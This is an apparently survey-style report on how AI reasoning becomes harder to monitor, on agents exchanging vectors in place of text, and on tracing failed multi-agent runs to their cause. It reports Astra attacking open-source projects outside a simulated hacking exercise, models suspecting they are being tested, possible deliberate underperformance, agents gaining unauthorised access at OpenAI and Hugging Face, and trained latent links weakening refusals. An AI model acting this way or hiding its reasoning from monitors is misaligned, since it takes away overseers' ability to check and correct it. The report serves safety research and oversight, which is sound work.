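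A low failure rate in one test also may not carry over to another. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, including attacks on open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

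Researchers need an agent's reasoning to interpret good behaviour, even in tests that count actions. An agent may leave an off-limits target alone because it respects the boundary or because it suspects a trap. In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because this awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days. If later models stop writing down such suspicions, the same low rates will look more reassuring even though the evidence is no stronger.

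Some failures also can't be identified from an agent's actions alone, because an agent that deliberately does poor work can produce the same output as one that makes an honest mistake. OpenAI expects monitors to catch highly destructive actions without access to the agent's reasoning, but not subtle misbehaviour like this.

### The dispute over the cause

Two days before the launch, The Information reported that Astra has a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The technique is recurrent depth, or looping. Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would allow only a limited amount of looping.

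OpenAI attributes the decline to capability, saying that Astra has more control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. This describes how the reasoning became less informative, but not which change in training or design caused this. In the system card, OpenAI says it is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the increase in control.

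Critics doubt that ordinary gains in capability could explain such a large drop. AISI put the time horizon for maths without written reasoning at 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. At the nine-month doubling time that Greenblatt estimated in 2025, that increase would take more than two years. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

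Controllability measures how often a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lower-case letters. High controllability is undesirable because it suggests a model could also shape its reasoning to mislead a reader. When the reasoning ran to about a thousand tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

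OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only control over the reasoning, but looping would more likely affect how much a model can work out without writing. OpenAI reports that the two abilities have risen together, which doesn't show that one causes the other or that both have the same source. Settling the question would require comparing two versions of Astra with otherwise similar training, one with loops and one without. The controlled tests of small looped models gave mixed results and can't replace that comparison.

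### What the November study adds

OpenAI's November 2026 study used two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought. Better pretraining and some architectural changes increased what models could do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over the chain of thought.

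The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. For N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better prediction plausibly improves silent reasoning because many texts state a result without the working. To predict the result, a model has to compute it before the next token.

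These findings support part of OpenAI's account, but they also weaken the contrast between capability and architecture. If looping helps a model predict text, its effect will appear as a gain in capability. It would be more useful to compare looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity do more reasoning without written steps, and argues that architecture can increase such reasoning further. The post calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

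The two proxies are useful as early warnings. Researchers can measure them without first catching a model misbehaving, and a rise in either removes a reason to trust the written reasoning. But they measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it usually does. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and one that can write in lower case on request may never disguise its reasoning unprompted. The proxies, which OpenAI calls imperfect, can also miss a decline. Astra's euphemisms in the coding tasks made monitoring harder, yet neither proxy measures how plainly a model writes. To find out how many failures a monitor misses, researchers still have to test it on runs where they know what happened.

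### Pachocki's position and the case for limits

Three days after the launch, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that chain-of-thought monitoring was OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. He argues that if training rewards only results and does not grade the reasoning, it gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He acknowledges that monitoring works only for behaviour that depends on written reasoning.

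Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Agents increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it less clear what counts as reasoning. Models are also getting better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without it. He hopes that new training methods, and monitors with direct access to a model's activations, can make up for some of the loss.

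He expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Until such standards exist, he hopes developers will slow down voluntarily. His strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI.

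The case for limiting opaque designs is mostly about what could come after Astra. A developer that has built a looped model can easily add more passes, and rivals may feel pressure to follow if the extra passes improve performance. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki has also warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. Constantin notes that under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator.

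In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on grounds of accountability that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. Their leading example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. In such a case, the agents' actions may show what they broke into, but investigators also want to know what the agents were trying to achieve.

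Which limit would work depends on the disputed cause. If looping explains much of the decline, a cap on opaque serial depth (the amount of computation between readable points) would address the cause directly, and auditors could check compliance from a model's design. If OpenAI is right about capability, an ordinary transformer could stay under the cap and still become hard to monitor. A minimum standard for monitorability would cover both cases, but it would depend on tests that a model might recognise and that researchers are still correcting.

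OpenAI has committed to a version of the second approach. It says in the system card that it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over, but it gives no number for the limit. It justified releasing Astra despite the decline by citing the model's better behaviour. This makes the tests that count actions especially important, because the simulation's flags become less reliable as the reasoning becomes less informative.

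AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes the weakening as part of a wider trend. The training method from Anwar and colleagues might slow that trend. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had degraded, but it is unknown whether it would do the same for a model as capable as Astra.

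## Agents that exchange text and agents that exchange vectors

When one agent checks invoices and another pays them, the first has to pass its findings to the second. Agents usually do this in writing, so the message also serves as a record. In latent communication, the first agent sends its internal vectors directly instead, and a person reading the log can tell only that a transfer took place.

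### What passes between the agents

When agents exchange text, the sender converts its internal state into tokens one at a time, and the receiver processes those tokens from its first layer upwards. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 latent methods, describes several ways to avoid converting to text and back.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system in which the sender passes on its hidden state for each token of its message. A small trained network rescales these vectors, and the receiver takes them in where word vectors would normally go.

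The sender can also pass on its key-value cache. As a transformer processes text, each attention layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The model caches both to avoid recomputing them. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the cached keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then mixes in their values. A receiver with the sender's cache can attend to everything the sender read and worked out, as if it had processed the material itself. This works directly only if both agents run the same model.

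Caches are large. A model with 36 layers, eight key-value heads per layer and 128 values per head stores 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers per token, or about 147 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The cache for a 1,000-token invoice would take up 147 megabytes, while the text would take up a few kilobytes. Liu gives a condition for when a transfer is worthwhile:

time saved > set-up time + S/B + alignment time + injection time

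where S is the size of the cache and B the bandwidth. Over a network that carries one gigabit per second, S/B for the invoice is about 1.2 seconds. Between two agents on the same chip, it is close to zero.

### How LatentMAS works

In LatentMAS, agents both reason and communicate in vectors. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built it to work with existing models, without any training. In the sequential version, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. A question passes through them as follows:

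1. The planner reads the question and its role instructions and computes its last hidden state, h.
2. The software converts h into a vector e that the model's first layer can accept, because hidden states from the top layer differ statistically from the word vectors the first layer normally receives. The conversion is e = h × Wₐ, where Wₐ ≈ W_out⁺ × W_in. W_in holds the model's input vectors for tokens, W_out holds the vectors it uses to score output tokens, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. The software computes Wₐ once, from the model's own weights.
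3. The planner takes e as its next input and repeats the process, for up to 80 latent steps, without writing a word.
4. The software copies the planner's cache, which covers the question, the instructions and the latent steps, and places it in front of the critic's own cache in every layer.
5. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer as text.

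Zou and colleagues prove that this transfer loses no information. The receiver gets exactly the keys and values it would have computed if it had processed the sender's outputs directly. The proof does not show that the receiver uses this information.

### Accuracy, cost and the ablation

Across nine benchmarks, sequential LatentMAS was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single model, but only 2.8% more accurate than the same four agents exchanging text. In a hierarchical version, where maths, science and code specialists report to a summariser, the average gain over text was 4.6%. Some individual gains are tiny in absolute terms, such as a rise from 53.3% to 56.7% on a set of 30 competition problems, which is one more correct answer.

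The efficiency gains are larger and more consistent. LatentMAS produced 70.8% fewer output tokens than text agents in the sequential version and 83.7% fewer in the hierarchical one, and ran about four times as fast in both.

Zou and colleagues tested which part of the design mattered by replacing either the latent reasoning or the latent messages with text. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B on school maths (GSM8K), Python programming (MBPP+) and medical exam questions (MedQA), along with the single-model and text-only scores from their main experiment.

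| Set-up | GSM8K | MBPP+ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 81.1% | 64.8% | 53.0% |
| Text reasoning, text messages | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Latent reasoning, text messages | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Text reasoning, latent messages | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| LatentMAS (both latent) | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning and vector messages both contribute, since both mixtures did worse than LatentMAS. But both mixtures also did worse than plain text agents. The mixture with text messages was at a disadvantage because each agent received only the last 128 tokens of the text. The mixture with vector messages had no such limit, yet it scored 1.5 to 3.8 points below plain text. In this comparison, switching the messages to vectors helped only when the reasoning was also latent.

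### Swapping the messages

A rise in accuracy after engineers add a latent channel does not show that the receiver used what the sender sent. In July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this in LatentMAS by intervening just before the message reaches the agent that writes the answer. They held everything else fixed and compared four settings:

- **No message.** The receiver works alone.
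- **Current example.** The receiver gets the real message about the question it has to answer.
- **Other example.** The receiver gets a message of similar length that the same senders produced for a different question from the same test.
- **Self-generated.** The receiver produces its own message about the question, with a matched amount of computation.

If A is the receiver's accuracy in each setting, then

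A(current) − A(none) = [A(other) − A(none)] + [A(current) − A(other)]

or, in words, overall effect = other-example effect + content effect. The equation always holds, because A(other) cancels out. The other-example effect is what remains when the message is about the wrong question, and the content effect is what the right message adds. The results are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | Overall effect | Other-example effect | Content effect |
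|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

If the receiver in the first row answers 90% of questions correctly on its own, a message about the wrong question lowers its accuracy to 83.83%. The right message adds 5.17 points to that, for 89%. Receiving a message therefore does considerable harm, and the right content makes up for most of it. An engineer who compared only 90% with 89% would miss both effects and conclude that the channel does almost nothing.

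On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, but 8.33 of those points remained when the message was about a different problem. Those 8.33 points can't come from anything the senders worked out about the problem at hand. They may come from extra computation, and the extra vectors in the cache might also shift the receiver's behaviour usefully.

A latent channel can therefore help or harm for reasons unrelated to its content, and final accuracy is not enough to detect this. The paying agent might make fewer mistakes once the company connects it to the checking agent, even if it learns nothing about the bank details. The company would then believe that every payment had passed a second check. The paying agent could also ignore a text message, but a clerk can compare that message with the payment.

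Useful content doesn't have to come from another agent. On GSM8K, the smaller model did 2 points worse with the other agent's real message than with its own, although this difference could be chance. But on MATH-500, the larger model did 10 points better with the other agent's real message than with its own, even though the content effect was under 2 points.

The samples are small. The first row of the table uses 100 questions with three runs each, and the MATH-500 rows use 60 and 40 questions with one run each. The 95% interval for the 6.67-point content effect is 0.42 to 12.50 points.

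### When the receiver needs the message

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, a larger audit of LatentMAS, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) found smaller content effects on standard benchmarks. They used 500 questions and five runs per setting. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, they measured a content effect of 1.52 points, compared with Zhang and Emu's 5.17. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the effect was statistically within 2.8 points of zero, a margin they chose because it matches the average gain over text that the LatentMAS paper reports.

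One case also shows why removing the message is a poor way to test whether its content matters. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MedQA by 14.7 points, while replacing it with a cache from another question lowered the score by 0.4.

The receiver could have solved these questions alone, so Cheng and colleagues also built a task it could not solve without the sender. The sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache of irrelevant pairs, it got 23% to 25% right, which is about chance. The vectors can therefore carry exact facts, and the receiver uses them when it has no other source.

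That makes a mix-up dangerous. When the receiver in this task got the cache for another question, about 64% of its answers matched the option the wrong cache pointed to. Liu also lists stale or misdirected caches among the recurring engineering failures of latent systems. If a software fault attached the cache for one invoice to another, the paying agent could send money to the wrong supplier's account. If the agents exchanged text instead, the clerk would see the wrong supplier's name in the message.

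Cheng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two other latent channels. They found a content effect of about 9 points for KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache. They detected no content effect for C2C, which translates one model's cache for use by a different model.

Training can make a receiver rely more on a message's content. Interlat's training rewards the receiver for responding differently to matching and mismatched messages. On simulated household tasks, Du and colleagues measured a success rate of 70.5% with the right message, 62.1% with no message and 61.4% with a message from a different task. The right message therefore gave a success rate about 9 percentage points higher than the wrong one. The same receiver reached 64.3% when given a written plan instead of vectors, but it had been trained on vectors. A separate model trained on written plans reached 67.1%.

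A receiver that relies on the content of messages is also hurt more by a bad one. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained a channel between two models that write by refining drafts, and gave each model one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver scored 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages about another question. Exchanging a single message just before the answer gave 87.8%, better than four rounds of messages, perhaps because early messages carried half-formed conclusions.

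### How text messages fail

Exchanging text also has well-documented problems. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems based on more than 1,600 annotated traces. According to Zhang and Emu, MAST describes 14 failure modes in three categories, one of which is misalignment between agents. Cemri and colleagues also report that multi-agent systems often barely outperform a single agent.

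Agents can lose coordination when their messages are ambiguous. Liu cites phrases such as "the previous step", which force the receiver to guess what the sender meant. If the checking agent writes "the account is fine", the paying agent has to guess whether this refers to the account on file or the one in the email. If the two agents understand their roles differently, each may assume that the other compares the numbers.

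Text also loses detail. A sender may find two readings of a blurred digit almost equally likely but report only the one it chose, so the receiver has no reason to look again. The sender could mention the doubt in a longer message, but then it would have more tokens to write and the receiver would have more to read.

Finally, agents inherit each other's errors, and their agreement can hide this. Zhang and Emu describe work by Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that communication can lead agents to the same answer, which then looks like independent confirmation.

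Latent messages help with some of these problems more than others. They can preserve the doubt about the digit, and copies of the same model are less likely to misinterpret each other's vectors than each other's phrases. But latent messages pass on errors just as text does. In one failed LatentMAS run on a maths problem, the refiner's working contained a wrong relationship between two quantities, and the solver used it.

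Exchanging text also lets non-specialists find faults. Annotators could build MAST because they could read the agents' messages. A clerk can see that "the account is fine" is too vague, and an engineer can then change what the checking agent has to report. If the agents exchanged a cache instead, the same investigation would need probes, decoders or many runs with swapped messages.

### How training the links changes behaviour

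Agents built on different models need a trained link to exchange vectors. This link is a small network that converts one model's hidden states into input for the other. Developers train only the links and leave the agents unchanged. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer, September 2026) found that training the links can still change how the whole system behaves.

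The team trained links between small open models, in three arrangements, on ordinary maths problems. They then scored each system from 0 to 100 on how fully it complied with harmful requests from four standard test sets, and compared the scores with those of the same agents communicating in text.

| Arrangement | Harmful compliance, text | Harmful compliance, latent | Tokens, text | Tokens, latent |
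|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 | 729 | 511 |
| Three agents in sequence | 3.2 | 31.7 | 1,042 | 501 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 | 1,123 | 532 |

Nobody had trained the links on harmful material. The latent systems did better than the text systems in five of six comparisons on maths and science questions. A developer who looked only at task accuracy and cost would have seen an improvement.

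Much of the change seems to happen at the start of the answer. In the two-agent system, the probability that the receiver began with a refusal was 0.84 with text messages and 0.29 with the trained link. When the researchers forced the first word to be "Sorry", harmful compliance fell from 31.1 to 1.6. The receiver could therefore still refuse, but the link made it less likely to begin a refusal. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded finished answers and included nothing to preserve refusals.

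Something similar could happen with the invoice agents. If the company trained a link only on invoices that the paying agent should pay, that agent might become less likely to refer doubtful ones to a clerk. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this, because only the link would have changed.

Retraining the links can also repair the system. Huzaifa and colleagues took links they had deliberately made unsafe and retrained them by rewarding refusals of harmful requests and correct answers to ordinary questions. Across nine such cases, average harmful compliance fell from 70.3 to 4.8, lower than with the original maths-trained links. Average maths accuracy was about the same as with the original links, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions was lower, at 33.6% compared with 36.4%. These scores would not show whether the repaired systems also refuse harmless requests that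 look suspicious.

The study covered small models and trained links. LatentMAS has no trained links, so the explanation that the training data lacked refusals does not apply to it, and its safety would need a separate test.

### Systems that use both

A hybrid system uses vectors for detail and text for whatever people or other software need to check. Liu recommends this where auditing is strict or where agents belong to different organisations. The sender would attach a latent message to a short written statement, and the system would link the two cryptographically so that nobody could change one without the other. The checking agent might write "accounts differ, refer to clerk" and attach the cache that led it to this conclusion.

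The cryptographic tie only shows that the text and the vectors belong together, and they could still imply different actions. To check for this, the company could adapt Zhang and Emu's method by keeping the written statement fixed, swapping the attached cache for one from another invoice, and seeing whether the payment changes. If it does, the statement does not fully explain the payment.

There is little evidence for hybrid messages between agents. Liu argues for them on design grounds, and in the LatentMAS ablation both mixtures did worse than text alone. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent writes a text response alongside its latent steps. Zou and colleagues checked this text by hand for 100 maths problems. It was correct in 77 of the 80 cases with a right final answer and contained errors in 18 of the 20 with a wrong one. That could help an engineer find the agent where a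 run went wrong. But the next agent never receives the text, and these results don't show that the text describes what the vectors contain, because a hard problem could cause errors in both.

The evidence is better for combining text and vectors within a single agent. In October 2026, some of the same researchers introduced HybridAgent, which reasons in vectors and switches to text for tool calls (Zou, Qi and colleagues, *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, 2026). With an 8-billion-parameter model, it solved 43.7% of a set of general assistant tasks, compared with 38.8% for the best text agent trained from the same model. Across model sizes, it used 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens than comparable text agents.

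HybridAgent's latent steps also appear unusually readable. To inspect one, the software looks up the word whose input vector is closest. When the researchers replaced every latent vector with the vector for that word, accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 84.6% to 82.6%. When they instead used latent vectors from a different problem, accuracy fell to 44.8%. The agent therefore relied on the content of its latent steps, and the nearest words captured most of what it needed. This is probably because training pushed the latent vectors towards those of the words in written solutions.

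HybridAgent's text shows its tool calls but only part of its reasoning. The visible part shrank during reinforcement learning as the agent did more of its reasoning in vectors, although the reward was not designed to encourage this.

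## Tracing a failed run back to its cause

When a payment goes to the wrong account, the company at first knows only that the run failed. Someone then has to identify which agent and which step caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. The step that looks wrong may come long after the one that needs fixing, because an agent can act sensibly on a false value from an earlier step.

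### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause with a thought experiment. Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one. Everything before t stays the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If the run now succeeds, the mistake at t was a decisive error. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, the step to find is

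t* = the smallest t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0

Suppose the invoice agent receives a forged invoice, with an email that gives a fraudster's account number.

| Step | What the agent does | Part in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the invoice and the email | None |
| 2 | Fetches the purchase order | None |
| 3 | Copies the account number from the email and saves it as "account on file" | Decisive error |
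| 4 | Fetches the delivery record | None |
| 5 | Notes the wrong delivery date | Harmless mistake |
| 6 | Compares the amount with the order | None |
| 7 | Compares the invoice's account with the "account on file" and finds a match | Passes the error on |
| 8 | Prepares a payment of 4,200 euros | Passes the error on |
| 9 | Sends the payment and gets a receipt that names an unknown account holder | First visible symptom |
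| 10 | Reports that it has paid the supplier | Repeats the error |

The agent makes the mistake at step 3, but the symptom appears at step 9. Correcting the delivery date would not have prevented the loss. If the agent had taken the number from the supplier file at step 3, the comparison at step 7 would have shown a mismatch, and the agent would have referred the invoice to a clerk. An engineer who looked only at step 9 might add a check on receipts, which arrive after the money has been sent.

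The agent could also have prevented the failure at step 7 by going back to the supplier file. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest step where a correction would have prevented the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame a later step if the component performing it had the explicit job of catching the error. They would blame step 7 if a separate checking agent performed it with instructions to confirm where the number came from, because the system could still recover until then. The choice of rule affects whether developers repair the agent that saved the number or the one that checked it.

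### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, each for a single question. The longest runs came from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand. For each failure, three experts labelled the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, or almost half an hour per run. The experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those through discussion.

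The team then tested three ways for a language model to investigate a failed run: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. In a ten-step run, a random guess would find the step 10% of the time. On the Magentic-One runs, the best method found the step in only 8.77% of cases.

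The invoice run shows how these methods can go wrong. A step-by-step reader might pass step 3, because saving an account number looks normal, and stop at the wrong date in step 5. A reader who has to choose a half might pick the second because it contains the suspicious receipt. The problem gets worse with longer logs. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on Who&When averages about 15% for runs of ten steps and falls to nearly zero for runs of about a hundred.

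### Following an error through the log

Several 2026 methods try to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, do this in four stages, with a language model making the judgements at each one:

1. The model describes how the task should be done, based on the request, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer. It does not see the steps in between, so the agents' mistaken reasoning cannot shape its expectations. It then summarises the log at three levels of detail and flags suspicious steps.
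2. It labels how the flagged steps relate to each other. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. The system drops steps whose effects never reached the final answer.
3. It keeps up to three candidates and asks whether each one introduced the error and whether correcting it would have led to the right answer. The earliest step that passes both tests becomes the provisional result.
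4. It compares this step with up to two neighbours on either side, arguing for and against each, and changes its choice if a neighbour fits better.

In the invoice run, FALAT should identify the supplier file as the expected source of the account number and therefore flag step 3. Step 7 depends on step 3, and the wrong date in step 5 doesn't affect any later step.

FALAT identified the exact step in at best 46.0% of runs from the automatically assembled systems and 29.1% of Magentic-One runs. It found the responsible agent in 68.0% and 73.0% of cases, respectively. Its weakest point is the test in the third stage, because the model only imagines the corrected run. Some of the design may be unnecessary for long logs. When Rafi and colleagues removed the description of how the task should go, exact-step accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points on the automatically assembled systems but did not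 fall on Magentic-One.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps the whole run before looking for mistakes. A language model infers the rules of the log's format, such as which result belongs to which tool request, and an ordinary program uses these rules to link steps. The model then adds links wherever a later step uses an earlier step's content. Next, it flags possible mistakes and traces where each came from and what it affected, which produces a smaller map of how the failure spread. Finally, it selects the decisive error by checking whether a correct action was feasible at that point and would have changed the outcome.

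In one Who&When run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12. Another compared the rankings at step 16 but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA therefore attributed the failure to step 16, as the human experts had.

With the language model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step that caused the failure in 52.7% of the 184 runs and the responsible agent in 72.3%. The next best method found the step in 43.5%. When answers within three steps also counted as correct, DeFA's lead nearly disappeared, with a score of 71.7% against 69.0% for the best competitor. With another model, DeFA did worse by this measure than reading the whole log at once. But most Who&When runs have at most ten steps, so a margin of three on either side can cover most of the log.

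The choice of benchmark can matter more than the method. Deng and colleagues also used 300 runs from Who&When Pro, whose creators planted the errors. Reading the whole log at once found the exact step in 68% to 72% of these runs, compared with 15% to 18% on Who&When. DeFA reached 80.3% on Who&When Pro. Planted errors may be much easier to find than errors agents make on their own, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

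Attribution can also help fix an agent. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual analysis.

### Learning from failed runs without step labels

Labelling decisive steps takes experts a long time, but a company can often detect automatically which runs failed. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) use such runs in a method called SOAP. A language model reads each log and produces an activation vector for every step. The model can be a separate, open one, so the method also works on logs from agents whose own activations are hidden.

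Most steps in a failed run are normal. SOAP therefore uses a standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, to find the main directions in which the vectors from many failed runs lie. The strongest directions may reflect shared formatting, and the weakest may be noise, so the researchers choose a band of directions that works well. Each step gets the score

S(t) = 1 / (q(t) + ε)

where q(t) is the average squared length of the step's vector along those directions and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Decisive errors tend to have a low q and therefore a high score.

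A visible symptom can still score higher than the mistake behind it. To correct for this, SOAP measures how much attention the reading model pays to each earlier step i when it processes a later step t. This gives a weight w(i, t). Each step then receives credit for the suspicious steps that depend on it:

B(i) = Σ w(i, t) × S(t) / Σ w(i, t)

final score = S(i) + γ × B(i)

The sums run over all later steps, and γ sets how much their scores count. Suppose step 3 of the invoice run scores 2.5, step 9 scores 3 and all others score 1. If only steps 7 and 9 draw on step 3, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, then B(3) is 2.6. With γ = 0.6, step 3's score rises to about 4.1. Step 9 is followed only by step 10, and its score rises to 3.6, so SOAP now picks step 3 instead of step 9.

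This correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the automatically assembled systems, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the Magentic-One runs, which average 52 steps. The method still needs some labels, because the researchers used labelled runs to choose the directions and γ. The table shows how often each method found the exact step.

| Method | Language model | Automatically assembled systems | Magentic-One |
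|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 52.7% (both sets combined) | |

These figures do not give a reliable ranking, because the models differ and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on only half of the runs, including only 29 from Magentic-One. Even the best methods miss the exact step about half the time, so an engineer should treat their answers as a place to start reading.

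### What attribution loses when the log is incomplete

Few experiments show how much written reasoning helps with attribution. A direct test would delete the reasoning from a log, keep everything else, and measure how often investigators still find the decisive step. None of the attribution studies above includes this test.

The closest work is by Chen and colleagues, who removed other parts of the log. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. It records each component's inputs and outputs, along with information about the system such as its design and the agents' instructions. The table shows the accuracy of an AI investigator that could look up different parts of the log.

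| What the investigator could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except information about the system | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Only the outputs of each step | 54% | 17% |

Because outputs can include written reasoning, much of that reasoning may have remained in every version. Chen and colleagues conclude that output-only logs mainly lack the context of each decision, not the reasoning. They estimate that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from such logs.

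In the invoice run, the output of step 3 is "account on file", followed by a number. That output would look the same whether the agent had opened the supplier file or copied the number from the email. The recorded inputs would show that the agent never received the supplier file. Reasoning such as "I'll use the account in the email" would also reveal the mistake, but only if the agent wrote it.

Chen and colleagues also let the investigator rerun the system from a suspected step to test the effect of a change. This raised exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, but a rerun at least tests whether a correction works.

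### Reconstructing missing reasoning

If an agent acted without writing out its reasoning, an investigator can try to reconstruct a plausible version later. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) does this with a second agent that uses the same model and settings. This agent receives the original prompt and output and fills in the reasoning between them. If the model cannot fill in text this way, the second agent solves the task again with written reasoning, and Watson discards every attempt that reaches a different output.

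Watson then checks the reasoning against the prompt. It hides one part of the prompt at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the output tokens change. Another language model rejects explanations that leave out the influential parts or focus on unimportant ones. Watson generates at least ten explanations that pass and summarises what they have in common.

In one case, a coding agent was looking in the wrong place for a bug in the web framework Django. Watson's reconstruction focused on a test file. A developer told the agent that the fix was not in any test file, and on the next attempt it found the right file. Larger tests showed little benefit. One coding agent found the right location in 75 of 103 tasks with hints based on Watson's reconstructions, compared with 71 with hints based on its answer alone. Another agent found it in 34 of 57 tasks with the reconstructions and 33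 with the answer alone. Neither difference was statistically significant.

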